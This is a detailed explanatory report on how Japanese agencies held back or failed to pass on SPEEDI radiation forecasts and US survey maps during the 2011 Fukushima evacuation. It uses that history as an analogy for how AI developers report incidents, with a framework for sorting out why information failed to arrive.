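# Withheld radiation forecasts at Fukushima and delayed incident reporting by AI developers

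## The Fukushima accident, the evacuation orders and what is being compared

The nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi, on the north-east coast of Japan, began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. In the first days, Japanese government agencies had maps from a computer system called SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information) that showed where the radioactive material was likely to drift. The agencies did not publish these maps while residents were leaving.

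AI developers, meaning companies that build and operate AI systems from chat models to self-driving cars, can be in a similar position. A developer may learn of a crash, an intrusion or a user in danger before anyone else, and police, regulators, other companies or families then make decisions whether or not the developer has told them. How similar the cases are depends a good deal on timing, so the exact times of events at Fukushima matter.

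### From the earthquake to the release of 15 March

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the plant's six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor still gives off heat after shutting down because the fragments of split atoms in its fuel keep decaying. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, puts this heat at a few per cent of full power at first and under 1% after a few hours. That is enough to ruin the fuel unless water keeps moving through the core, and almost all the systems that move the water need electricity. The earthquake had already knocked out the outside supply, so diesel generators took over. About 45 minutes later, a wave roughly 15 m high came over a 5 m seawall and flooded the generators' cooling systems and the switchgear, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current.

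The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported the blackout to the authorities at 15:42. At 16:45 it reported that it could not inject emergency cooling water into Units 1 and 2. According to TEPCO's later computer analysis, cited in Callen and Homma's *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public*, the water in Unit 1 fell below the fuel at 18:10. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03, when one core was probably already overheating.

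The accident worsened over the next three and a half days, according to the chronology in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards. Hydrogen from the damaged cores leaked into the reactor buildings. The Unit 1 building exploded at 15:36 on 12 March and the Unit 3 building at 11:01 on 14 March. Soon after 06:00 on 15 March, an explosion wrecked the upper part of Unit 4. At about the same time, a pressure reading in Unit 2 dropped, a sign that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, might have failed. At 09:00 that day, the dose rate at the main gate was nearly 12 millisieverts per hour, the highest since the accident began.

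The release that did most damage on land came from Unit 2, the only one of the three melted reactors whose building did not explode. According to a reconstruction by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation, the wind first carried the plume of radioactive material south-west, then gradually turned until the plume was moving north-north-west. Rain, and possibly snow, washed the material out of the air during 15 March and into the following morning. UNSCEAR attributes the heavy deposits north-west of the plant to this sequence.

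### Becquerels, sieverts and dose rates

Fallout figures use two units. The becquerel (Bq) measures the amount of radioactive material. One becquerel is one atomic decay per second, a tiny amount. The sievert measures the radiation dose a person receives, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to different organs. One sievert is a very large dose, so most figures are in millisieverts (mSv, thousandths) or microsieverts (μSv, millionths). A dose rate is the dose received per hour, so a person's total dose depends on how long they stay in the area.

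Natural background radiation gives the average person about 2.4 mSv a year, according to the IAEA. Someone standing at the plant's main gate at 09:00 on 15 March would have received that dose in 12 minutes. That night a monitoring car measured 330 μSv/h near Hirusone, a district of the town of Namie outside the evacuation zone, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the government inquiry's interim report. At that rate, a person would receive a year's background dose in a little over seven hours. Ten years after the accident, UNSCEAR's chair reported no documented ill health among residents directly attributable to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021).

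### Five orders in under four days

The authorities issued five orders between the evening of 11 March and the morning of 15 March. All five covered circles or rings centred on the plant.

| Time | Order | Reason for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Leave within 2 km (Fukushima's governor) | Regular emergency drills covered this area |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Leave within 3 km; stay indoors from 3 to 10 km (national government) | An IAEA document and earlier drills both used 3 km |
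| 12 March, 05:44 | Leave within 10 km | Pressure in Unit 1 was rising and operators had not managed to vent it; 10 km was the edge of the existing planning zone |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Leave within 20 km | The Unit 1 building had exploded |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Further explosions, a fire at Unit 4 and high readings at the plant |

(To vent a reactor is to let steam out of the containment on purpose before the pressure breaks it. Some radioactive material escapes with the steam.)

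Japan's Ministry of the Environment counted 51,207 residents under the 10 km order. The IAEA puts the total at about 78,000 after the order was extended to 20 km. The order to stay indoors lasted ten days, far longer than anyone had planned for. Shops and banks closed, deliveries stopped, and on 25 March the government advised people under that order to leave voluntarily, though many had already gone.

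The ministers chose all of these distances based on the state of the plant, not on a forecast of where the radioactive material would go. The plan had called for officials to compare projected doses with fixed thresholds of 10 mSv for staying indoors and 50 mSv for leaving. Those projections required an estimate of how much the reactors were releasing, which was unavailable because of the loss of power and data lines.

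Callen and Homma make a serious case for clearing the near zone in every direction as soon as conditions at the plant point to fuel damage. They argue that nobody can predict when a damaged reactor's containment will fail, how much radioactive material will escape or which way the wind will carry it. In the worst accidents, people within about 2 to 5 km could suffer injury or death within hours, and waiting for measurements would mean that exposure had already started. On this view, the fault at Fukushima was that the first evacuation order came too late, about four hours after TEPCO's second report.

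The argument is much weaker 30 km out, and weaker again once a plume has passed. A review cited by UNSCEAR estimates that about 80% of the caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive metal, ended up in the North Pacific. The caesium that fell on land was spread very unevenly. The IAEA gives levels of the order of 10 million Bq per square metre in the worst places to the north-west, compared with around 10,000 just outside the most affected parts of the prefecture. A circular zone fits this pattern poorly. Extending its radius from 20 to 30 km more than doubles the area and takes in a lot of lightly affected land, but still misses some of the hot spots.

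The government took more than five weeks to draw zones based on measurements. On 18 March the Nuclear Safety Commission, an expert advisory body, asked whether there were houses near the points beyond 30 km where readings were high. Two days later it concluded that levels would fall and that the zones could stay as they were. On 29 March it estimated that a person who had regularly spent time outdoors in the worst of these areas since 15 March might have received about 28 mSv, or 21 mSv allowing for the shelter of a wooden house. Both figures were above the threshold for staying indoors, and officials in Namie and the village of Iitate were told to keep residents inside as much as possible.

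On 11 April the government announced a new kind of evacuation zone, which it formally established on 22 April. *Designation of Areas under Evacuation Orders*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, defines the zone as areas where people were highly likely to receive more than 20 mSv in the year after the accident, so evacuation no longer depended on distance alone. Residents had about a month to leave, and Callen and Homma date the first departures to 15 May, two months after the rain.

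### Who was supposed to decide

Five bodies matter for what follows.

- The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated nuclear plants from inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and its head ran the secretariat of the national emergency headquarters.
- The education and science ministry (MEXT) maintained SPEEDI and supported local radiation monitoring.
- The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) reported to the prime minister, supervised NISA and wrote the guidelines that contained the dose thresholds.
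- The local headquarters, in a building called the Off-site Centre 5 km from the reactors, had the job of gathering measurements and coordinating the response on the ground.
- The prime minister's office in Tokyo issued the national evacuation orders.

The local headquarters and NISA's secretariat were supposed to prepare those orders, but the Off-site Centre had hardly any working communications, and 23 of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts were out of action. Monitoring cars ran short of fuel, got flat tyres and fell into cracks in the road. On 15 March rising radiation forced the staff to move from the centre to the prefectural offices, about 60 km from the plant, and they left most of their monitoring equipment behind.

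Decisions moved to the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, where ministers questioned the NSC's chairman, NISA's deputy head and TEPCO executives. The government's crisis centre, with staff from various ministries, was in the basement of the same building. A meeting there on 16 March, after the rain had already fallen on the north-west, finally settled who would handle the readings from beyond 20 km. MEXT would collect and publish them, the NSC would evaluate them, and the emergency headquarters would act on the evaluation.

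### Three ways information fails to arrive

For an AI developer, incident information is whatever the company knows about a harmful or dangerous event involving its system, or about warning signs of one. Video of a collision from a self-driving car's cameras would count, as would a chat account that staff have flagged because its user describes plans for violence. Information that is partial or later turns out to be wrong still counts if somebody else's decision could reasonably have depended on it.

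Such information can fail to reach the people who need it in three ways, and Japan in March 2011 had examples of each.

Information can be *withheld*, meaning that someone decides not to release it. The NSC began evaluating radiation readings on 16 March but published none of its evaluations until 25 March. According to the Cabinet Secretariat chapter, this was because the government's chief spokesman was already covering the subject at press conferences.

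Information may also be *not passed on*, meaning that it stops somewhere between offices without anyone having chosen to stop it. This happened with the evacuation orders. Telephone calls took so long to get through that most municipalities learned of the orders from television and other media, and the inquiry could not confirm that most of those in the zone had ever received official notice.

Information is *not recognised* when whoever holds it does not see what it means. Several offices received SPEEDI maps in the first days but did not use them, because the maps showed the direction of drift but not actual doses.

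Evacuating residents cannot tell whether officials delayed a forecast deliberately, failed to transmit it, or dismissed it as useless, and the effect on them may be identical. But each failure needs a different remedy. A legal duty to publish can change the mind of an official who would rather wait, but it does little when communications fail and nothing when the official has dismissed the forecast. Deadlines for reporting incidents have the same weakness if they run from the moment of discovery, since a company that has not understood what it is looking at will not think it has discovered an incident.

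### Four questions for every case

Knowing that information failed to arrive does not establish that the failure hurt anyone. That takes four further questions, which apply to a reactor and a chatbot alike:

1. Who held the information?
2. Who was making a decision without it?
3. What could that person have done with it?
4. How long was the action window, the time in which the person could still have avoided the harm?

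Iodine tablets illustrate these questions. Ordinary iodine, taken in time, keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Local authorities had stocks of tablets within 10 km of the plant, but they did not know when to tell people to take them and depended on the national government for that advice. They could have handed out the tablets at once, and the IAEA notes that some did so on their own initiative while others waited. According to Callen and Homma, the tablets need to be taken before a person breathes in radioactive iodine or within one to two hours afterwards. The national advice came on 16 March, after the areas it covered had been evacuated and days too late for anyone who had inhaled the plume of 12 March.

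The IAEA distinguishes urgent protective actions, which normally have to happen within hours, from early ones such as relocation, which can take days or weeks and can usually be based on measurements. A family living on contaminated ground in Iitate received its dose gradually, so a warning that arrived a week late would still have spared it the later exposure. AI incidents vary at least as widely in how quickly they cause harm. An intruder in another company's network may finish within hours, whereas harm to a person who confides in a chatbot every night can build up over months, giving someone who knew about it many chances to step in.

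## What SPEEDI calculated, who had the results and why they were not published

SPEEDI dates from the 1980s. *Mobilizing Nuclear Bias* (Cleveland 2014), a study based mainly on interviews with officials, diplomats and experts, traces it to the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident. An Associated Press investigation of August 2011 put its cost at 11 billion yen, about $140 million. SPEEDI was the last in a chain of computers. The forecasts officials had in March 2011 were those it could still produce after the earlier computers had failed.

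### From reactor readings to a map of doses

The government's emergency manual set out four steps.

1. A TEPCO computer at the plant gathers readings from the reactors and sends them down a dedicated government line.
2. The readings reach ERSS, the Emergency Response Support System, which NISA activates in an emergency. ERSS predicts how the accident will develop and estimates the source term, meaning the amount, type and timing of the radioactive material released.
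3. MEXT feeds the source term into SPEEDI, which combines it with weather data and the shape of the land.
4. SPEEDI draws a map of concentrations in the air and of doses. The map goes to NISA, the NSC, the prefecture and the Off-site Centre, where officials use it to decide who should stay indoors and who should leave.

Officials had practised this in Fukushima in 2008. On 11 March 2011 the first step failed in two places, according to the government inquiry's final report, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. The relay that passed TEPCO's data to the government line was in a training building with no emergency generator, and it stopped working at 14:47, a minute after the earthquake. TEPCO had tried to connect a backup battery in November 2010 but found that the cable was too short, and it had not finished the job four months later. The government's own line then failed at 16:43 (a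 diagram in the same report has 16:34). A longer cable would therefore have kept the readings coming for about two hours, all before the water in Unit 1 fell below the fuel.

SPEEDI itself still worked. MEXT ordered it into emergency mode at 16:40, and its operator, the Nuclear Safety Technology Center, had switched it over by 16:49. Because the center had no source term, it assumed that the plant was releasing 1 becquerel per hour and calculated where that would go, a method called unit-release calculation. The first run started with the weather at 16:00, and the center repeated the calculation every hour.

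Each hourly map covered a square 25 km across and forecast two hours ahead, according to *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, a review by Masamichi Chino of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research body. The operator did not widen the square to 100 km until 08:00 on 16 March. A 25 km square around the plant includes the nearest towns but ends well short of the village of Iitate. To forecast further ahead, officials had to order a special run.

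### Direction without dose

A unit-release map lets readers compare dose rates between places even when nobody knows the real release. Suppose the map shows 0.4 trillionths of a microsievert per hour in village A and 0.1 trillionths in village B. Dose rates rise in proportion to the release, so village A's rate would be four times village B's whatever the size of the release.

| | Village A | Village B |
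|---|---|---|
| Map, for a release of 1 Bq/h | 0.4 trillionths of a μSv/h | 0.1 trillionths of a μSv/h |
| If the real release is 1 trillion Bq/h | 0.4 μSv/h | 0.1 μSv/h |
| If the real release is 1,000 trillion Bq/h | 400 μSv/h | 100 μSv/h |

Nobody needs to do anything if the release is the smaller one, since 0.4 μSv/h is not far above natural background. With the larger release, people in village A would reach the 10 mSv threshold for staying indoors in 25 hours. An official with only the unit-release map cannot tell which release is happening, so cannot use the map to decide whether village A should evacuate. But a family that is leaving anyway can see that village B is the better place to go, because village A gets four times as much radiation whatever the size of the release.

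A measurement on the ground recovers the missing scale:

actual release = unit release × measured dose rate ÷ calculated dose rate

If a monitoring car in village B reads 50 μSv/h, the real release is 50 divided by 0.1 trillionths, or 500 trillion Bq/h. The dose rate in village A should then be about 200 μSv/h, even if no one has measured it there. The same method works with concentrations in the air. Chino's (2015) slides, *WSPEEDIによるソースターム推定と汚染拡大プロセスの解明*, give an example in which the unit-release run predicts a ten-billionth of a Bq/m³ at a location where instruments measure 1 Bq/m³, so the real release is 10 billion Bq/h. Both calculations require the forecast to put the plume in roughly the right place. If the plume passed a few kilometres to one side of the monitoring car, the low reading would make the whole release look too small.

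The NSC began working backwards in this way on 17 March, with help from JAEA and the Japan Chemical Analysis Center, and had a result at about 09:00 on 23 March. It was probably waiting for measurements for much of that time. Monitoring had barely worked in the first days, much of the material had blown out to sea, and the MEXT dust samples that Chino lists among the data for such estimates begin only on 20 March.

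The calculation put infants' thyroid doses above 100 mSv, the level at which the NSC's guidelines called for iodine tablets, in some places outside the evacuation zone, to the north-west and south. At a meeting chaired by the prime minister, Naoto Kan, officials and experts reasoned that the figures were too high because they were calculated for a child who spent 24 hours a day outdoors. They left the zones unchanged and decided to check the thyroids of children in the affected areas instead.

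### What the hourly maps showed

Through the night of 11 March and until noon on 12 March, the hourly maps showed the material drifting out to sea. That afternoon the forecast direction swung from south to west and then to north-west and north, within an hour or two of the explosion at Unit 1. By 20:00 the forecast direction was out to sea again, and it stayed that way for most of the night.

The most important maps, those for 15 March, showed the plume heading south-west until noon, then west to north-west from 13:00 until 02:00 the next morning. Chino later compared the hourly maps with measurements and found them roughly right on 12, 15 and 16 March, allowing for a lag of a few hours.

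After the explosion heard at about 06:00 on 15 March, NISA's emergency response centre at the economy ministry asked for a special SPEEDI run to forecast where iodine would settle over the 24 hours from 09:00. It had the map by 06:51. According to Chino, the map already showed the contamination that would lie on the ground to the north-west that evening.

### Who received the results

SPEEDI's operator sent the hourly maps to MEXT, the emergency response centre, the NSC, the Off-site Centre, Fukushima Prefecture and JAEA. The inquiry's interim report, also from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, names only one office that used them, the prefecture's monitoring centre. It received a single email at about 23:00 on 11 March and consulted it when planning the next day's measurements. The other recipients set the maps aside because they did not show actual doses, and did not think to publish them.

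Several agencies also ordered runs based on an assumed source term. NISA ordered 45 between 11 and 15 March, and MEXT ordered 38 between 12 and 16 March. The NSC asked for one on the night of 12 March and kept the result among its own members, advisers and staff, because it considered such results suitable only for internal discussion.

These maps did show doses, but the doses depended on a guess about the size of the release. MEXT's list of its runs, *文部科学省におけるSPEEDI計算図形一覧*, includes two that the ministry received on 12 March. The first, received at 11:55, assumed a release lasting two hours from 13:00, at a tenth of the size of a standard "hypothetical accident". The second, received at 12:36, covered the same two hours but assumed ten times the hypothetical accident, a release a hundred times larger than in the first run. Nobody had a measurement with which to choose between them.

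NISA's first forecast came closest to reaching the people making decisions. Just after 01:30 on 12 March, NISA staff received the forecast, which was for Unit 1, and sent it to the prime minister's office, noting that its reliability was low because the source term was assumed. Cabinet Secretariat staff tried to share it with the ministry officials stationed in the basement crisis centre, but they treated it as reference material, and neither they nor NISA reported it to Kan. About four hours later, the government extended the evacuation zone to 10 km.

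Kan told parliament that June that he "had no idea what sort of information was available". The Associated Press reported that he had led a nuclear drill that used SPEEDI the year before.

Tetsuro Fukuyama, the deputy chief cabinet secretary and a politician close to Kan, may have heard of SPEEDI on 15 March. According to Cleveland, a spokesman in the prime minister's office told him about it after noticing Twitter posts by Ryugo Hayano, a physicist at the University of Tokyo. Cleveland also writes that Kan Suzuki, a vice-minister at MEXT, learned of SPEEDI from Hayano and confirmed only on 19 March that it was running. That date is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's final report, in which Suzuki proposes on 16 March that the NSC should take over SPEEDI.

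Fukushima Prefecture also received the maps. The earthquake had cut its data link and left its SPEEDI terminal inaccessible in a damaged building, so SPEEDI's operator emailed the maps from the night of 12 March. Asahi Shimbun's *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast fiasco* reports that, by the prefecture's own count, 86 emails with forecasts arrived between 12 and 16 March and employees deleted 65 of them without using them for the evacuation. The governor, Yuhei Sato, said staff had overlooked the data among many other documents. The Associated Press's 2011 report that the forecasts never reached local authorities is correct for the town mayors it interviewed, but not for the prefecture.

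The Off-site Centre did act on a forecast. From 14 March it was receiving 24-hour predictions for planning its measurements, and the one that arrived at 02:32 on 15 March showed dose rates rising south of the plant in the morning and to the north-west in the evening. Chino cites MEXT's own investigation for the claim that this forecast allowed officials to send a monitoring team straight to the north-western high-dose area. The 330 μSv/h reading in Namie came that same night. (MEXT had first given the place as Hirusone and corrected it in 2012 to Kawafusa, also in Namie.)

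So officials trusted the forecast enough to choose a monitoring car's route, but nobody offered it to the towns that were choosing evacuation routes. A wrong forecast was a greater risk for the towns, because it might have left residents worse off than before, while a monitoring team would have lost only a few hours. But the towns were evacuating anyway and had no better information.

### What the Americans received

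Cleveland reports that Japan gave SPEEDI data to the US embassy and military in hourly reports from 14 March, nine days before the public saw any. Stars and Stripes' *Japan, US tried to calm public even while fearing the worst* (2012) also reports that MEXT gave data to US forces on 14 March, but does not establish that the data were SPEEDI maps. Elsewhere in the study, Cleveland says that information about the system reached the Americans after Fukuyama heard of it on 15 March, so the 14 March date is slightly uncertain.

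An email in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2011), is firmer evidence. At 01:33 on 16 March, SPEEDI's operator sent out the 01:00 maps of wind, air concentration and dose rate. The US embassy in Tokyo forwarded them within half an hour, and by 02:10 Japanese time they had reached the NRC's emergency teams near Washington. American officials therefore had current SPEEDI maps at least a week before the Japanese public did.

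Many people in Japan understandably took this as a sign that their government cared more about diplomacy than about residents. But Fukushima prefecture was receiving SPEEDI maps by email over the same days, so the Americans had nothing that its officials lacked. The episode does weaken the argument that the maps were too unreliable to leave the government. A specialist who knows what 1 Bq/h means is less likely to misread them than a frightened resident is, but a mayor could have learned most of what mattered from one sentence explaining that the maps show where the material is heading, not how much there is.

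### The American survey maps

Within a week of the accident, the Japanese government also had actual measurements of the contaminated area, made from American aircraft. Japan had tried to make its own on 12 March, when a military helicopter flew to a sports park in northern Japan to collect a team from the Nuclear Safety Technology Center. The helicopter landed at about 13:00, its crew found no one there, and it left ten minutes later. The team arrived by 14:30. MEXT made its first measurements from the air on 25 March.

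The US Department of Energy flew its own radiation survey from 17 March. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Government ignored U.S. radiation monitoring data in days after 3/11* (2012), the resulting map was based on 40 hours of flying within about 45 km of the plant. It showed a band with dose rates above 125 μSv/h running north-west through Namie and Iitate. Eight hours at that rate gives a dose of 1 mSv, the official annual limit for a member of the public.

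The US embassy emailed maps to Japan's foreign ministry on 18 and 20 March, and the ministry forwarded them to NISA and MEXT. The maps reached NISA's international affairs office. The inquiry thought the monitoring staff had very likely seen them, but could not establish whether senior officials or those responsible for residents had. A former NISA official told Asahi Shimbun that a large radiation map had hung on a whiteboard in the emergency response centre. The official said NISA was busy with the reactors and thought of monitoring as MEXT's job.

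By its own account, MEXT received the data on 20 March and saw that the pattern matched measurements made on the ground. Asahi Shimbun reported that the ministry then failed to pass the maps to the NSC. The inquiry's final report, published the following month, corrects the newspaper's report. On 21 March MEXT noticed that the NSC did not have the maps and asked the foreign ministry to send them. But the NSC had decided the day before to leave the zones unchanged, apparently without the best map the government had.

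The United States had reportedly asked Japan to keep the data confidential, which was one good reason for not publishing it at once. On 21 March MEXT asked for permission to release it, and the US Department of Energy published the maps itself a day or two later. MEXT linked to them on its website on 30 March.

But officials could still have used the maps within the government to warn Iitate while keeping them from the public. Itaru Watanabe, a senior MEXT official, told Asahi Shimbun that nobody at the time had thought of using the maps to help residents who were leaving. He also said that the ministry did not know how accurate the measurements were, although according to the inquiry it had already found that they matched its own. Yukio Edano, chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman during the accident, apologised in June 2012 for the failure to use the maps, according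 to *Japan officials failed to use US data on spread of Fukushima radiation*.

### The reasons officials gave

Most officials said that the forecasts were useless without a source term. Haruki Madarame, the NSC's chairman, called the data no better than "a mere weather report". That is a fairly accurate description of a unit-release map, but a weather report can still help people plan a journey, and the 1 Bq/h runs followed the NSC's own monitoring guidelines. Akira Tsubosaka, a senior official in charge of running SPEEDI, told the Associated Press that the system had worked as intended and that the government should have used it to set evacuation zones. The inquiry said that the maps could not give doses but could have helped in deciding which way to send people.

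MEXT's own review better explains why the objection carried so much weight. Asahi Shimbun's *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* reported in July 2012 that the ministry argued it had followed the disaster plan by ordering the runs and sending out the results. The plan had no instructions for handling a forecast that wasn't based on real release data. MEXT conceded that it should have considered briefing other parts of the government. On this account, every office on the distribution list was sent the maps, but nobody at those offices was responsible for working out how an incomplete map could still be used.

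Another reason was fear of the public's reaction, though the evidence for this conflicts. On 15 March journalists pressed MEXT to release the forecasts. Officials then briefed the minister, Yoshiaki Takaki, and other senior figures on a simulation made with SPEEDI and its worldwide version, WSPEEDI. The simulation assumed that all the radioactive material escaped at once, which had not happened, and showed highly radioactive clouds moving over north-eastern Japan. The inquiry's interim report quoted someone at the meeting as warning of "unnecessary confusion". The final report deleted the remark because others who attended effectively denied it.

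The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) describes an internal MEXT memorandum of 19 March, which records a decision at a meeting that the forecast "could by no means be released to the public". A ministry official said that the memorandum was inaccurate and that senior officials had made no such decision. Suzuki denied that anyone had assumed a total release, contradicting the inquiry, and said that publishing such an estimate could have caused panic.

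The memorandum was written four days after the meeting and is decent evidence of what its writers believed had happened, but the inquiry found only that the meeting reached no concrete decision on publication. Whichever account is right, the dispute is mostly about the worst-case run. There was a reasonable case for withholding that run, or at least for not publishing it without a long explanation. The case for withholding the hourly maps was much weaker, because they contained no frightening doses.

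Responsibility for SPEEDI then became unclear. The NSC was given the job of evaluating radiation readings at a meeting on the morning of 16 March, but no one there mentioned SPEEDI. Later that day Suzuki told MEXT's leaders that the NSC should run SPEEDI and publish its results, since it was now responsible for evaluation. They agreed, and MEXT told the NSC orally and sent over the two SPEEDI operators who had been working in MEXT's emergency centre.

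The NSC took the message to mean only that it could now order runs without going through MEXT. MEXT thought the NSC had taken over the whole system and was therefore responsible for publication, but the NSC did not know this. The confusion began on the morning of 16 March, so it helps explain why nobody published the maps in the days that followed, but not why nobody published them on 15 March, when people could have used the north-west forecast.

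Goshi Hosono, an adviser to Kan who later became the minister in charge of the crisis, gave his own explanation in The New York Times' *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril*. He said that the early data were incomplete and inaccurate, that he first saw them on 23 March, and that the government made them public that day.

### From the first release to the last

On 23 March the government released less than Hosono's account suggests. The NSC presented its back-calculated doses at a press conference at about 21:00, but the hourly maps and the runs by NISA and MEXT stayed unpublished.

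Over the next weeks MEXT, NISA and the NSC discussed with the prime minister's office how to answer requests under Japan's freedom of information law. By mid-April they had more or less agreed on a partial policy:

- They would disclose the hourly unit-release maps.
- They would disclose back-calculated doses once the NSC judged them reliable enough.
- They would not disclose runs based on an assumed source term, because these would confuse people.

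The policy undermines the explanation that the unit-release maps were unfit for the public, since the agencies now put those maps first among the results they were prepared to disclose. They still did not release them. The government had already shown the public one set of maps without real doses. On 5 April, on Edano's instruction, the Japan Meteorological Agency had published dispersion forecasts that it had made for the IAEA using a total release of 1 Bq.

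In late April, news reports accused the government of hiding the SPEEDI results. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation expert advising Kan, resigned in protest and wrote in a confidential report that the failure to use the forecasts had left residents at risk of more radiation exposure than necessary. On 25 April the three agencies asked Edano to approve the policy of partial publication. He told them to publish everything, and they had put the results on their websites by 3 May.

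Even that was incomplete. According to Radiation News (2011), a blog that reposted Japanese news, MEXT admitted in June that it had overlooked 37 hourly forecasts for Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant further south, and NISA turned out to have missed five of its own runs.

### Withheld, not passed on or not recognised

| Information | Where it stopped | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor readings, 11 March | A relay without power and a dead government line | Not passed on |
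| Hourly unit-release maps, 11–15 March | MEXT, NISA and the NSC | Not recognised |
| NISA's Unit 1 forecast, 12 March | The crisis centre in the prime minister's office | Not recognised, so not passed on |
| The NSC's own run, 12 March | The NSC | Withheld |
| Emailed maps, 12–16 March | Fukushima Prefecture | Not recognised |
| Worst-case run, 15 March | MEXT's leadership | Probably withheld |
| SPEEDI results, 16–23 March | Between MEXT and the NSC | Not passed on |
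| American survey maps, from 18 March | NISA and MEXT | Not passed on to the NSC until 21 March or later; withheld from the public at American request |
| Runs with an assumed source term, mid-April | MEXT, NISA and the NSC | Withheld |

Some of these entries are open to argument. Cabinet Secretariat staff read the Unit 1 forecast and chose not to take it to Kan, which could be called withholding. But they seem to have done so because NISA had told them it was unreliable, and people who hide information usually think it matters. The hourly maps were not withheld at first, because hardly anyone saw a use for them, but they were being withheld by mid-April, when three agencies had agreed that they were fit to disclose and still had not published them.

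The best-documented decision to withhold forecasts, the partial policy of mid-April, therefore came about a month after the rain of 15 March, too late to help anyone choose an evacuation route. While people were still choosing routes, the maps were mostly with officials who did not think they were worth passing on.

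## Where evacuees went and what it cost them

While officials in Tokyo and in Fukushima's prefectural offices were setting the SPEEDI maps aside, the towns near the plant chose their own destinations based on distance from the reactors and which roads were open. Two of those choices later became notorious because they sent people north-west, towards land that rain contaminated on 15 March. But most residents of Namie had moved on before that rain. The highest doses in the town came from a smaller plume on 12 March, which reached people who had not yet left or who had gone north.

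### From Namie to Tsushima and Nihonmatsu

Namie's town office stood 7 to 8 km from the plant and was already sheltering people from the tsunami-hit coast. *Estimation of the Early Cs-137 Intake of Evacuees* (Kim, Igarashi and colleagues) reports that TEPCO had agreed to notify the town of any emergency but did not. Like most of the municipalities around the plant, the town had to rely on television reports. According to *Difference in the Cesium Body Contents of Affected Area Residents* (Igarashi, Kim and colleagues, 2020), on the morning of 12 March the town told about 19,600 residents living within 20 km of the plant to leave, hours before the government ordered them to.

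The town moved its office to a branch in Tsushima, a district in its north-west corner just beyond the 20 km line. Many residents followed by car, bus and minibus along Route 114. The drive normally took 30 to 40 minutes, but it took them several hours. Others stopped in three districts between 10 and 20 km from the plant and had to move again that evening.

Tsushima seemed safe to the people who reached it. Asahi Shimbun's *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* describes how Kazushige Takahashi took his wife and teenage son to his family home there and found it already full. About 80 evacuees had packed into a community centre nearby. As late as 14 March, people were cooking and children were playing outdoors. Takahashi said that most people thought only about their distance from the plant.

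On 15 March the mayor decided to move everyone to Nihonmatsu, about 50 km west of the plant. When each family left mattered a good deal, because the plume reached the neighbouring municipalities of Kawamata and Iitate only that afternoon. A family that left early would have been ahead of it, while one still in Tsushima that evening would have been there when it rained.

*Reconstruction of Residents' Thyroid Equivalent Doses* (Ohba, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the best indication of how many people were still in Tsushima when the plume arrived. In its sample of 100 children and teenagers from Namie, seven were there. If the rest of Namie's roughly 21,500 residents moved in the same way, about 1,500 people would have been there. With a sample this small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 600 to 3,000.

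Katsurao, a village next to Tsushima, evacuated a day earlier. At about 21:00 on 14 March the regional fire department told village officials that the Off-site Centre was about to evacuate. The village had spent two days debating whether to go, with very little information. It decided to leave because the government was leaving the centre, put residents on buses at 22:00 and finished by 23:50.

### From Minamisoma by the Iitate road

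After the 20 km evacuation order of 12 March, Minamisoma, the city north of Namie, first moved people from its southern ward, Odaka, to its central ward, Haramachi. On 15 March Haramachi came under the order to stay indoors, and the city began helping anyone who wanted to leave.

Evacuees had three roads to choose from, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. The road south to Iwaki ran very close to the plant. The road north to Sendai followed the coast, and people assumed that the earthquake and tsunami had badly damaged it. That left the road inland through Iitate and Kawamata, which many residents took without knowing that the radioactive plume was spreading in the same direction.

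The inquiry's interim report says "many" took the Iitate road but gives no figure. By early November, 23,129 people from Minamisoma were living elsewhere, 14,401 of them outside the prefecture, but this is only an upper limit on how many took that road. Residents left over several weeks, some on buses that the city chartered between 18 and 20 March and again on 25 March.

Some evacuees went no further than Iitate. Yoshinobu and Chieko Hayashi drove there from Haramachi after the explosion of 14 March because Chieko's brother lived in the village. "I thought that was the safest place," she told Asahi Shimbun. As many as 20 relatives and other evacuees gathered in the house, and they needed five or six days to work out from news reports that radiation levels in Iitate were high.

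### An hour on the road and two weeks in the village

The reading of 330 μSv/h from Namie on the night of 15 March gives a rough idea of how much difference this made. Suppose that a family spent an hour driving through an area with that dose rate:

330 μSv/h × 1 hour = 330 μSv, or 0.33 mSv

The NSC's estimate of 28 mSv for people outdoors in the worst areas from 15 to 28 March is about the dose from 85 of those one-hour drives. Its lower estimate of 21 mSv, which allows for the shelter of a wooden house, is about the dose from 64 drives.

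This estimate covers only radiation from outside the body, not what people breathed in. It probably overstates the dose from the drive because it applies one very high reading to the whole road. The gap is still wide enough to show that passing through was much less dangerous than stopping, and that the people who lived there were most at risk.

### Why Iitate waited until 22 April

Iitate lies mostly beyond 30 km from the plant, outside all five early orders. On 16 March, Hiroshi Kanno, a resident, went to the village's emergency office and demanded an evacuation. The official in charge told him only that no instructions had come from the central government. The government designated the village for evacuation on 22 April, 38 days after the plume arrived, along with the parts of Namie beyond 20 km.

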